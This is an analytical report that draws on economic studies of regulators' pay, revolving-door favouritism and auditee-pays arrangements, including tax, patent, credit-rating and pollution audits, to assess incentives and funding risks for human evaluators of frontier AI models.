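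Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026), in a summary also called *Escaping Pay for Performance*, suggest that agencies worried about losing technical staff might do better to raise pay caps and improve appraisals than to rely on stronger performance pay. Britain's technical allowance is closer to this advice than a bonus would be. In their commentary *When Paying Regulators for Performance Backfires*, they warn that a badly designed reform means "paying regulators to train for their next private sector job".

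### Promotion as an incentive at the SEC

Officials can also have a financial reason to work hard without a bonus, because promotion brings a higher salary. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, Kalmenovitz (2019) studied this incentive among 1,914 SEC enforcement lawyers employed between 2002 and 2017, matching them to 3,178 cases the agency filed in court.

SEC lawyers move up one grade at a time within the same office. Kalmenovitz measured each lawyer's incentive as the top salary in the next grade divided by the lawyer's present salary. A lawyer earning $160,000 who could rise to $200,000 would have an incentive of 1.25, and the average was 1.23. About 10 per cent of lawyers were promoted each year, and having filed at least one case the year before raised the chance of promotion by roughly two percentage points.

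Lawyers with more to gain filed more cases. About 35 per cent of the lawyers filed at least one case in a given year. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of incentives raised that chance by 5 percentage points.

Kalmenovitz found that lawyers with stronger incentives took on harder cases rather than filing lots of easy ones. They were more likely to allege fraud and to bring cases that ran alongside criminal prosecutions. They also named more defendants, and when they settled they were more likely to get someone banned from the industry. Perhaps this is because the supervisors who decide promotions can distinguish serious cases, such as Ponzi schemes, from minor ones, such as late filings. Judging whole careers may distort people's work less than paying them for each case.

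Showing that the incentive caused the extra work is harder, because lawyers who earn little for their grade tend to be newer and may be keener for other reasons. Kalmenovitz compared people in the same grade, office and year, and also used chance differences in the raises from the SEC's 2002 pay reform. The agency gave everyone a 6 per cent raise and then rounded each salary up to the next step on a new scale. A lawyer whose raise brought her to $121,560 was moved up to $122,399, gaining an extra $839 by chance. A larger gain from rounding left a lawyer slightly closer to the next grade's top salary, with slightly less reason to compete for it.

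Lawyers who gained less from the rounding did file more cases. But this test covers only 301 people, and the average gain was $914. Scaled up from these small sums, the estimate implies that an ordinary increase in incentives would make lawyers about 50% more likely to file a case. That effect seems too large, and Kalmenovitz himself urges caution about this test.

These results weaken the claim that officials whose pay depends on grade have no financial reason to work hard. They also suggest that promotion incentives can avoid some of the trade-off between effort and retention, since lawyers who filed more cases were, if anything, slightly less likely to leave. Promotion mattered most in small groups, where each lawyer had a better chance of being promoted. AI safety bodies are small too, but someone on a two-year contract may leave before any promotion is due.

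Case counts also leave out violations that a regulator fails to notice. The SEC's action against Bernard Madoff appears in this research as an example of a serious case, but the SEC filed it only after Madoff had confessed, and several of its earlier inquiries had failed to uncover his fraud. Enforcement data include the lawyers' work on the final case but not their colleagues' earlier failures to find the fraud. For an AI evaluator, wrongly finding no problem is the error that matters most.

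### Bonuses and bribes in Punjab

The studies of American regulators could only examine reforms that governments had already chosen. For *Tax Farming Redux* (2016), Khan, Khwaja and Olken persuaded the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to assign performance pay at random. The province divides its towns into 482 property tax areas, each with a team of three officials. For two years, teams in 218 of these areas could earn bonuses averaging 30 per cent of the revenue they collected above a target based on past revenue. Many officials at least doubled their salaries.

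By the end of the second year, teams with bonuses collected about 10 per cent more tax than the others. Almost all of the increase came from a small number of valuable properties that the officials had been undertaxing and now assessed correctly. Most owners paid no more tax, but they reported that bribes had become more common and that the going rate for one had risen by about 32 per cent.

A bonus can raise bribes. Suppose a landlord owes an extra 10,000 rupees in tax and bribes the inspector to overlook it. Under the new scheme, the team would get 3,000 rupees for collecting that tax, so the inspector now wants at least 3,000 more to keep quiet. Some landlords find this too expensive and pay the tax, while others pay the larger bribe. The inspectors reported working no more hours than before, which suggests that much of the extra revenue came from ending old deals rather than searching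 harder.

A bonus for reporting dangerous abilities would work in a similar way on an evaluator whom a developer could influence, by raising the amount the developer would have to pay for the evaluator's silence. The bonus helps only if that amount is more than the developer is willing to pay, and a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release could pay far more than a landlord in Lahore.

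Khan and colleagues also compared three kinds of bonus, which matters more for AI evaluators because their output is hard to measure. The first rewarded revenue alone and raised the current year's tax by about 16 per cent. The second was raised or lowered according to the accuracy of assessments and taxpayers' reported satisfaction. Revenue rose by about 8 per cent, and taxpayers were only slightly happier. The third used a long list of criteria and let the department adjust the bonus at its discretion. Revenue rose by less than 4 per cent, which could have been chance, and taxpayers thought worse of the department than in areas with no bonuses.

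An AI safety body has no revenue to count, so it would almost certainly have to use something like the third scheme. This was one trial in one tax department, and a small institute whose managers understand the technical work might do better. Still, it is discouraging that the third scheme did worst, because it was the most flexible and should have been the best at rewarding hard-to-measure work.

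Tax assessments did not become more or less accurate overall. The researchers could check this because Punjab calculates the tax from a formula, so surveyors could measure a property and work out the correct bill. The manager of an AI safety evaluator has no comparable formula for checking the evaluator's work.

### Whom higher pay attracts

Raising everybody's salary can change who applies for the job. The best evidence comes from Mexico, where in 2011 the government was hiring 350 people to improve public services in poor and often violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) reports an experiment that randomly varied the advertised salary between recruitment sites. Sixty-five sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month and 41 advertised 3,750, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research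 network that promotes randomised trials.

Applicants attracted by the higher salary had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs than those attracted by the lower one. They also scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test, a modest difference that would move an applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. They scored slightly higher on a test of how much they cared about public service, though the researchers had worried that more money would attract people who cared less. About 43 per cent of people offered a job at the lower salary accepted it, and the higher salary raised that by 15 percentage points.

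Higher pay mattered most for unattractive posts. Among people offered the lower salary, each extra ten kilometres from home reduced the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, while distance had almost no effect among those offered the higher salary. Higher pay might similarly help an AI safety body recruit people who would have to undergo security vetting or move to Washington.

One of the two Mexican salaries was below and the other above the 4,276 pesos that applicants had earned on average in their last jobs, so the higher offer was a raise for many of them. A government that raises an AI researcher's pay from half to two-thirds of what a company offers still pays less than the company, so the raise may have a smaller effect. The Mexican study also covered only recruitment and, as J-PAL notes, did not examine whether the more able applicants did the job better.

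In a Ugandan trial reported in *Essays in Development*, Deserranno (2020) varied how much people expected to earn in a new community health job. Higher expected pay attracted more applicants and made it easier to fill posts. But people took the higher pay as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and some of the most public-spirited people didn't apply. Retention and performance suffered because those people tended to stay longest and perform best.

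The two results may differ because the Ugandan job was new and the pay was one of the few clues about what it involved. Experienced AI researchers can learn what a safety institute does by reading its reports, so higher pay is less likely to give them the wrong impression of the job, although it might if the institute stopped publishing.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed recruits further than the Mexican study could. Zambia was creating a new health job, and the ministry's director of research wanted to know what would happen if the job offered a career. Oriana Bandiera later told the American Economic Association of a worry that this would attract people "with less sense of community". To test this, the researchers made career prospects part of the offer in some places but not in others.

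The ministry was partly right, because the offer of a career did attract applicants who were less devoted to helping others, but only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants cared just as much as the rest, and they got the jobs. They provided more services, more people used the clinics, and child malnutrition fell by 25 per cent compared with areas that had recruited without the career offer.

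This is better evidence than a test score or a count of documents, because the job was meant to improve children's health. The result also depended heavily on selection, since a ministry that hired at random from the larger pool might well have ended up with the less committed applicants. For AI safety bodies, the Zambian and Mexican trials provide a reasonable case for better pay and a visible career path, provided that their recruiters can recognise talent.

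### Errors too rare to count

An AI evaluator's worst errors are too rare for researchers to see them fall within a few years, as they can with child malnutrition. If a new pay scheme cut the chance of clearing a dangerous model from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a government would need about 2,300 evaluations each under the old scheme and the new one to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Britain's institute had reported testing just over 30 models. The government would also have to find out which of the cleared models had been dangerous.

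A trial could get results faster by hiding known dangers in test models and counting how many the evaluators find. If one pay scheme raised the share found from 50 to 60 per cent, fewer than 400 attempts under each scheme would probably be enough to show it, or about eight attempts each for 100 evaluators. But evaluators who know a danger is there will keep looking for it, so the institute would have to mix the planted models in with ordinary work without telling them. Some evaluators could then still decide after an uneventful first week that there was nothing to find.

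## Whether regulators favour future employers

Many regulators can get their biggest pay rise by leaving. Chen and colleagues traced 904 people who left American financial regulators. Their government salaries averaged about $135,000, and their first jobs afterwards paid an estimated $299,000, including bonuses. More than 40 per cent went straight into jobs at director level or above. Performance pay increased the number who left, but regulators on fixed salaries can also want these jobs.

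Economists make two opposite predictions about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials' decisions. One is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former congressman, on analysts who hope to work for a company they rate. He said that criticising the company and then expecting a job "goes against what we know about human nature". Such leniency doesn't require a corrupt deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) point out in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that people avoid annoying someone from whom they will soon want a favour.

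The other prediction is that officials work harder, to build and demonstrate skills that companies will pay for. A bank under investigation wants to hire someone who knows how investigators think, and a record of winning difficult cases helps an official get hired. In an extension of their model, Bond and Glode show how less skilled people might start in regulation to learn the trade, and the most successful learners might then move to banks in mid-career. The public would get some years of hard work from its best regulators before losing them.

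Both predictions can be true of the same person, who might be diligent in general but lenient towards one company. Comparing regulators who leave with regulators who stay could miss that leniency. A better test is to compare how the same regulator treats a future employer and other companies.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

Tabakovic and Wollmann studied this at the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide which inventions deserve patents. Many examiners leave for the law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. The cover page of each letter from the office names the firm and the examiner, so the firm knows who made the decision. Supervisors have to approve the decisions but mostly rubber-stamp them.

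The researchers matched just over a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical specialty, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from a firm they liked.

| Firm that filed the application | Increase in the chance of a patent |
|---|---|
| The firm that later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points |
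| Another firm in the same ZIP code | 4.2 to 7.5 points |
| Another firm elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 points, the lowest of which could be chance |

Examiners granted 63 per cent of applications overall. An examiner with that grant rate would grant between 71 and 75 per cent of applications from a future employer. The leniency towards nearby firms makes sense if examiners know which city they want to work in but not which firm there will have a vacancy.

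An innocent explanation is that some examiners thought highly of a firm's work, so they approved more of it and later applied for a job there. Several other results count against this. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 points in weak years, although an examiner's opinion of a firm's work shouldn't depend on the job market. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed showed no such preference.

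The extra patents seem to have been worse, too. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of an invention's quality. Examiners also let future employers claim more. They normally made applicants add about 65 words of qualifications to their broadest claim, but required 11 to 14 fewer words from future employers.

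This is good evidence of favouritism, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even Finnegan Henderson, the law firm that hired the most examiners, hired only 48. With the strictest controls, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percentage points. Also, citations measure how influential an invention was, not whether it met the legal standard for a patent.

Examiners who later joined law firms were not worse examiners in general. Across all their work, the patents they granted received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore warn against using their results to argue for banning such moves, since the prospect of a better job might attract good examiners and make them work harder.

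### Credit analysts

Analysts at credit rating agencies often go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If a company's finances really improve, every agency should raise its rating, so a rise at only one agency may be a sign of favouritism. The paper found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not those of other companies. The inflated ratings also became less informative, judged by market measures of credit quality.

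Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate a modest effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings. This comparison also can't fully rule out that an analyst had come to admire a company for reasons that other agencies didn't share.

Kempf found a similar mixture of skill and favouritism among analysts at the rating agency Moody's who rated securitised debt, which is made by pooling loans. Those whom investment banks later hired were more accurate, on average, than other analysts rating similar securities at the same time. But they did no better than their colleagues on the small fraction of securities that their future employers had underwritten. ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector* reports that their work on those securities began to get worse in their last year at Moody's.

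### Officials who keep their pay down

These studies can't identify people who want to leave until they have left. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) identifies them while they are still in government. For a year after leaving, senior American officials may not contact their old agency to influence it on someone else's behalf, or represent or advise foreign entities. The restriction applies only above a base salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who hopes to become a lobbyist might therefore prefer earning $172,000 to earning $173,000.

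The researchers searched about 22 million yearly pay records from 2004 to 2021 for an unusual number of salaries just below the line, and found one at 33 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC. They used the rest of each agency's salaries to predict how many people should have been just above the line, and inferred that the missing people had stayed below it on purpose. On average across the 33 agencies, 49 per cent of the predicted number were missing. The officials who held down their pay gave up about $6,400 a year.

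In their model, the largest share of salary that an official will sacrifice is

*λθτ*/(*r* − *µ*).

Here *λ* is the yearly chance of a private job offer, *θ* is how attractive private pay is compared with government pay, *τ* is the fraction of private earnings that the restriction would cost, *r* is the rate at which the official discounts future income, and *µ* is salary growth. Suppose that *λ* is 10 per cent, *θ* is 1.5, *τ* is 3 per cent and *r* − *µ* is 6 per cent. The official would give up as much as 7.5 per cent of salary to avoid a one-year restriction.

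The 49 per cent figure describes people whose salaries would otherwise have been just above the threshold, so it doesn't mean that half of all regulators at these agencies were planning to leave. Only about 4 per cent of the agencies' employees were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. The estimate also depends on the method used, and an earlier version of the research, in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), estimated that 32 per cent of employees at 13 agencies responded to the threshold.

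SEC staff do seem to have kept their salaries below the line that triggered the restriction, because they clustered there only after their exemption ended in 2014. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff also kept their salaries below a threshold that triggered limits on lobbying.

Kalmenovitz and his co-authors compared SEC enforcement lawyers just above and just below the line to learn whether the prospect of an outside job affected their work. The new restriction made private jobs less valuable for lawyers just above the line, so those lawyers should have become tougher if hoping for such a job makes people lenient. They did become tougher, bringing more cases than lawyers just below the line, including more fraud cases and more cases that the defendants contested.

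This is weaker evidence than the clustering, because after 2014 the lawyers knew about the restriction and could choose whether to be above or below the threshold. Only about 6 per cent of those near the threshold were above it, or fewer than 60 yearly records. These lawyers may have planned to stay at the SEC and cared more about its work. The researchers also found that agencies with clustering had about 15 per cent fewer regulations than other agencies, but agencies' jobs differ so much that this is weak evidence about leniency.

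### Lawyers and bank regulators who were tougher

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) also mostly supports the skill account, though it found some signs of favouritism. It compared the later careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers with the results of 284 civil cases about false accounting that they worked on between 1990 and 2007. According to Governance Intelligence's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties*, which describes an early version of the paper, lawyers who left for firms that defended SEC targets had recovered a larger share of investors' losses. They were also more likely to have named the chief executive as a defendant, and their cases were more likely to involve criminal proceedings.

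These results show that law firms hire tough prosecutors, but not that the hope of a job made anyone tougher. A talented lawyer would probably win more cases and get better job offers anyway. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that the toughness was not specific to defendants whose law firms later hired the prosecutors, so the study can't rule out favours to particular firms.

The sample also leaves out cases that the SEC dropped. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that former SEC employees contacted current ones long before investigations reached litigation. A lawyer who filed only the five strongest of ten justified cases and won them all would have a better record per case than one who filed all ten and won seven, even though the second would have held more wrongdoers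 to account.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used career histories from a large set of public CVs to study bank regulators. It found that more people moved between regulators and private employers, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, they should have hired more regulators when enforcement was weak. The study's main limitation is that it tracked staff flows, not individual regulators' decisions. Banks in trouble may need anyone who understands the rules, and some of the people they hired could still have done them favours.

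In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) traced the careers of senior federal regulators from college onward. Those who had moved between government and industry enforced more strictly and managed more complex regulations than those who hadn't. But the people who get the most difficult government jobs may also be the ones companies most want to hire, so this is weak evidence about incentives.

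Companies have reasons other than past favours to hire former officials. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left government within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio think this is because the former regulators know how government works. An official who expects companies to pay for that knowledge has less need to please any one of them.

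### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Regulators can differ greatly in leniency for reasons other than the revolving door. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a schedule set in advance. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how state and federal officials applied the same rules to the same banks.

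Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge. At least some of the extra downgrades were probably justified, because banks failed more often in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

The researchers attributed the difference mainly to state officials' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to their more limited resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. The result is a reason not to assume that career prospects explain most leniency, but these prospects are hard to measure, and the study could not test whether a particular examiner favoured a particular bank.

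This comparison also weakens the case against fixed salaries. Neither group of examiners had their own money at stake when a bank failed, yet one was much tougher than the other. Pay levels may have affected whom each employer could hire, but what each employer wanted from its examiners seems to have mattered more. An AI safety body whose government wants to attract AI companies could be lenient for the same reason as the state examiners, even if none of its staff wanted a job at one of those companies.

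### Moves between AI institutes and companies

People have moved in both directions between AI companies and the government bodies that test their models. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before joining the American institute. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, before they joined the British one. Elizabeth Kelly was the American institute's first director when it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and she joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing public suggests that she had favoured the company.

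We know about these moves because the people are prominent. The later careers of ordinary testers would be more informative, because testers decide when to stop looking for a danger. However, neither institute routinely publishes where its former testers go to work.

American conflict-of-interest rules cover the time before, during and after an official's government job. New officials must normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. Officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own finances, including the value of their shares, or the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. After leaving, they can never contact their old agency on another party's behalf about a specific matter they personally handled. The ban lasts two years for other specific matters that were pending under their responsibility.

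For up to two years after they leave, British civil servants may need permission to take a new job, and EU staff have to notify their institution of new jobs. Both employers can impose conditions.

These rules have two weaknesses for AI evaluation. The American rule on job negotiations doesn't cover an evaluator who hopes for an offer but hasn't started talking to anyone. Patent examiners were lenient even towards firms that never hired them, which suggests that much of the problem arises before any negotiation. The American restrictions on former officials also mostly limit contact with their old agency. An evaluator could join a developer immediately after leaving government and help it prepare for the next round of government tests, as long as someone else spoke to the testers.

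Recusal, which means staying out of matters where one has a conflict of interest, also rules out much of an evaluator's work when there are so few companies to evaluate. A bank examiner who can't work on one bank can easily work on another. Strict recusal would have kept Collin Burns away from both Anthropic and OpenAI for his first year as director.

Under the bill to establish the American centre in law, the centre's technical experts could earn enough to trigger the one-year lobbying restriction that some SEC lawyers avoided. Few of the experts would probably turn down the money to avoid it, because a researcher who returns to a company to build models has little need to lobby a former employer.

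### Which prediction fits AI evaluators

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should depend on which agency an official leaves and which job they take. For AI evaluators, the right restrictions probably also depend on which part of the work is at issue.

Finding a flaw that an AI company missed is a good way for an evaluator to impress it, because developers want this skill and employ people to break into their own models. The hope of a job should therefore encourage evaluators to search thoroughly, particularly when they report flaws privately and the company can fix them before release.

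An evaluator is much less likely to impress a company by recommending that it delay its model or by publishing a finding that embarrasses it. At that stage, AI evaluators look more like the patent examiners. Their possible employers are few, pay much more than government, and are hiring rapidly, and patent examiners were most lenient when firms were hiring rapidly. But AI evaluators usually work in teams, so a lenient evaluator has to persuade colleagues who may have different career plans.

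Research on capture in AI policy has mostly studied kinds of influence other than the prospect of industry jobs. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry affects regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews help identify what to worry about, but they record experts' opinions, not how often capture happens.

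*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with evaluators than with legislators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. The paper describes the growing acceptance of such arrangements, in which the company sets the terms, as an early sign of capture. The evaluators would learn more, but they would work every day alongside people who might later hire them, like bank examiners with offices inside a bank.

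No study has measured whether AI evaluators are more lenient towards companies they might join, or whether they work harder to impress those companies. To have a good chance of detecting leniency as large as the patent examiners', researchers would need about 475 judgments about likely employers and as many about other companies. They would also need to know who made each judgment and where that person went next. Current model evaluations can't support a good study, because there are only a few dozen, mostly done by teams and partly secret.

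## Who pays outside AI evaluators, and how payment affects their findings

An outside evaluator can have a reason to please an AI company that may be its customer, even if none of the evaluator's staff want to work there. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors, an arrangement called "auditee pays". The best evidence on how this affects findings comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to change how auditors got their work and their pay.

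### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

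Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four parts:

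- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for real measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
- In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

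Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers unannounced to plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

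Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings from plant-hired auditors falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the pool paid them, so the drop can't be due to more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The size of the effect is uncertain, since a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

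### Which part of the package worked

Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks all began together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. For instance, plants that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones even if a central pool paid the fee.

The higher fee alone was probably not enough to make auditors report honestly. Doing the work honestly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old price. Auditors would have earned more by inventing the readings, so the risk of getting caught must have mattered. The fee still had to be high enough for auditors to afford the measurements.

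When the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend. That suggests the bonus itself made auditors more honest, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at once, so another change at that time could have caused the jump.

These results count against the claim that having money at stake makes people careful. The plant-hired auditors had money at stake, which gave them a reason to file false reports. In the first year of the new system, auditors earned the same whatever they reported, and their reported readings were already higher than those of plant-hired auditors. Fixed pay was therefore part of the solution, although these auditors also faced regular checks that many salaried officials never face.

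The second year's results support a narrower objection to fixed salaries, which is that paying for accuracy may work better than a flat fee if the employer can measure accuracy cheaply. The bonus also avoided the problem with the old prosecutors' bounties, because an auditor earned no more for reporting a violation than for correctly reporting that a plant had none.

### Credit ratings

In credit rating, the auditee-pays model is called "issuer pays" because the company or bank that issues debt pays an agency to grade it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top grade for a package of mortgages from one agency could try another.

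Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Differences in the agencies' methods wouldn't explain why the gap depended on the business at stake.

Griffin and Tang found a similar pattern within a single agency that rated securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. Later downgrades were more likely where the two teams' accuracy differed. Both teams had the same reputation to protect, so the agency's reputation alone did not make the issuing team as careful as the monitoring team.

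Reforms have mostly let issuers keep choosing who evaluates them. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to charge upfront, so an agency keeps its fee even if the issuer dislikes the rating, but it may still lose the issuer's next job. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had earlier supported making companies change their financial auditors regularly, but the 2002 Sarbanes–Oxley Act did not require it. Gujarat had such a rule, and its auditors still filed false reports. An auditor who has to give up one customer needs to find another, and a reputation for leniency makes that easier.

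### How AI evaluators are funded now

METR refuses money from AI companies. It says its supporters include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* says METR also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But METR uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, for evaluating them and for its own research and engineering.

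Refusing payment from AI companies makes it harder for evaluators to hire. Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to assess increasingly complicated safety arguments, so it needs people who might otherwise work at those companies. It therefore has to compete with the companies on pay without charging them for its work.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes the opposite approach. In *Our norms*, it says that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that it generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it does not accept miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Under these rules, as with credit ratings paid for upfront, Apollo keeps its present fee after an unwelcome finding but could still lose the next contract.

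FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, caps its income from for-profit AI developers at 10 per cent of its annual revenue, according to its policy statement, *We are committed to transparency*. If all those developers stopped hiring FAR.AI after a critical report, it could still pay most of its staff. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

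A third non-profit, AVERI, promotes independent auditing but doesn't carry out audits. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced it in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of operations. Its funders include an AI insurance company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI accepts free model access from developers but no cash.

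AVERI and METR disagree about donations from AI company employees. Brundage thinks these donors want more accountability because they have seen the companies from inside. But some of them probably also own shares that could lose value after a harsh audit. This conflict of interest matters less for AVERI than it would for METR because AVERI doesn't judge individual companies, though it helps write the standards others will use to judge them.

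Philanthropy can also influence findings. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, lists in *Our funding* a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the foundation Coefficient Giving, which also supports AVERI. A foundation gains nothing when a dangerous model passes, but evaluators who rely on donors worried about catastrophe may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result than after a reassuring one. Having donors with different views would reduce the temptation to raise false alarms.

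### What free access costs an evaluator

Free access to models is also a kind of payment, and a company can stop providing it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares funding arrangements in 12 African evaluation projects. It treats a philanthropic grant as giving an evaluator control over its resources for as long as the grant lasts, but company credits as giving only partial control, because the company can withdraw them. Evaluators may therefore avoid upsetting a company even if it has never threatened them.

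Refusing payment from a developer removes only part of the developer's influence over an evaluator. An evaluator with enough money could buy the credits it needs, but it would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or read internal records.

Free credits might also lead an evaluator to use a developer's own model to help check that developer's work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model is likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose the developer and the auditor each miss a certain fault 10 per cent of the time. Both would miss it 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 5.5 per cent of the time if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator who can afford a competitor's model may avoid some of this overlap.

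The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues say it requires evaluators to have enough access, computing power and time, and to control their methods and how they present results. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that it also covers pay that depends on results. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. An evaluator could meet all these conditions even if the company being evaluated chose it, paid it and decided whether to hire it again.

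### Evaluators and auditors hired by the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place evaluators inside their companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice, and that disputes over publishing findings soon began. They consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague.

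A consulting firm may also earn more from its other work for an AI company than from evaluating the company's models. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses regularly moving evaluators between companies and making them wait before joining a company they have evaluated. Rotation requires new people to learn each company's systems, and waiting periods make recruitment harder. The paper also describes excluding everyone who has ever had a connection to a frontier developer as impractical. If an organisation has too few staff for rotation, colleagues who work outside the company could regularly review the findings. These measures protect against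 bias from friendships and hopes of a job, but they don't remove the organisation's incentive to please the company in order to get its next contract.

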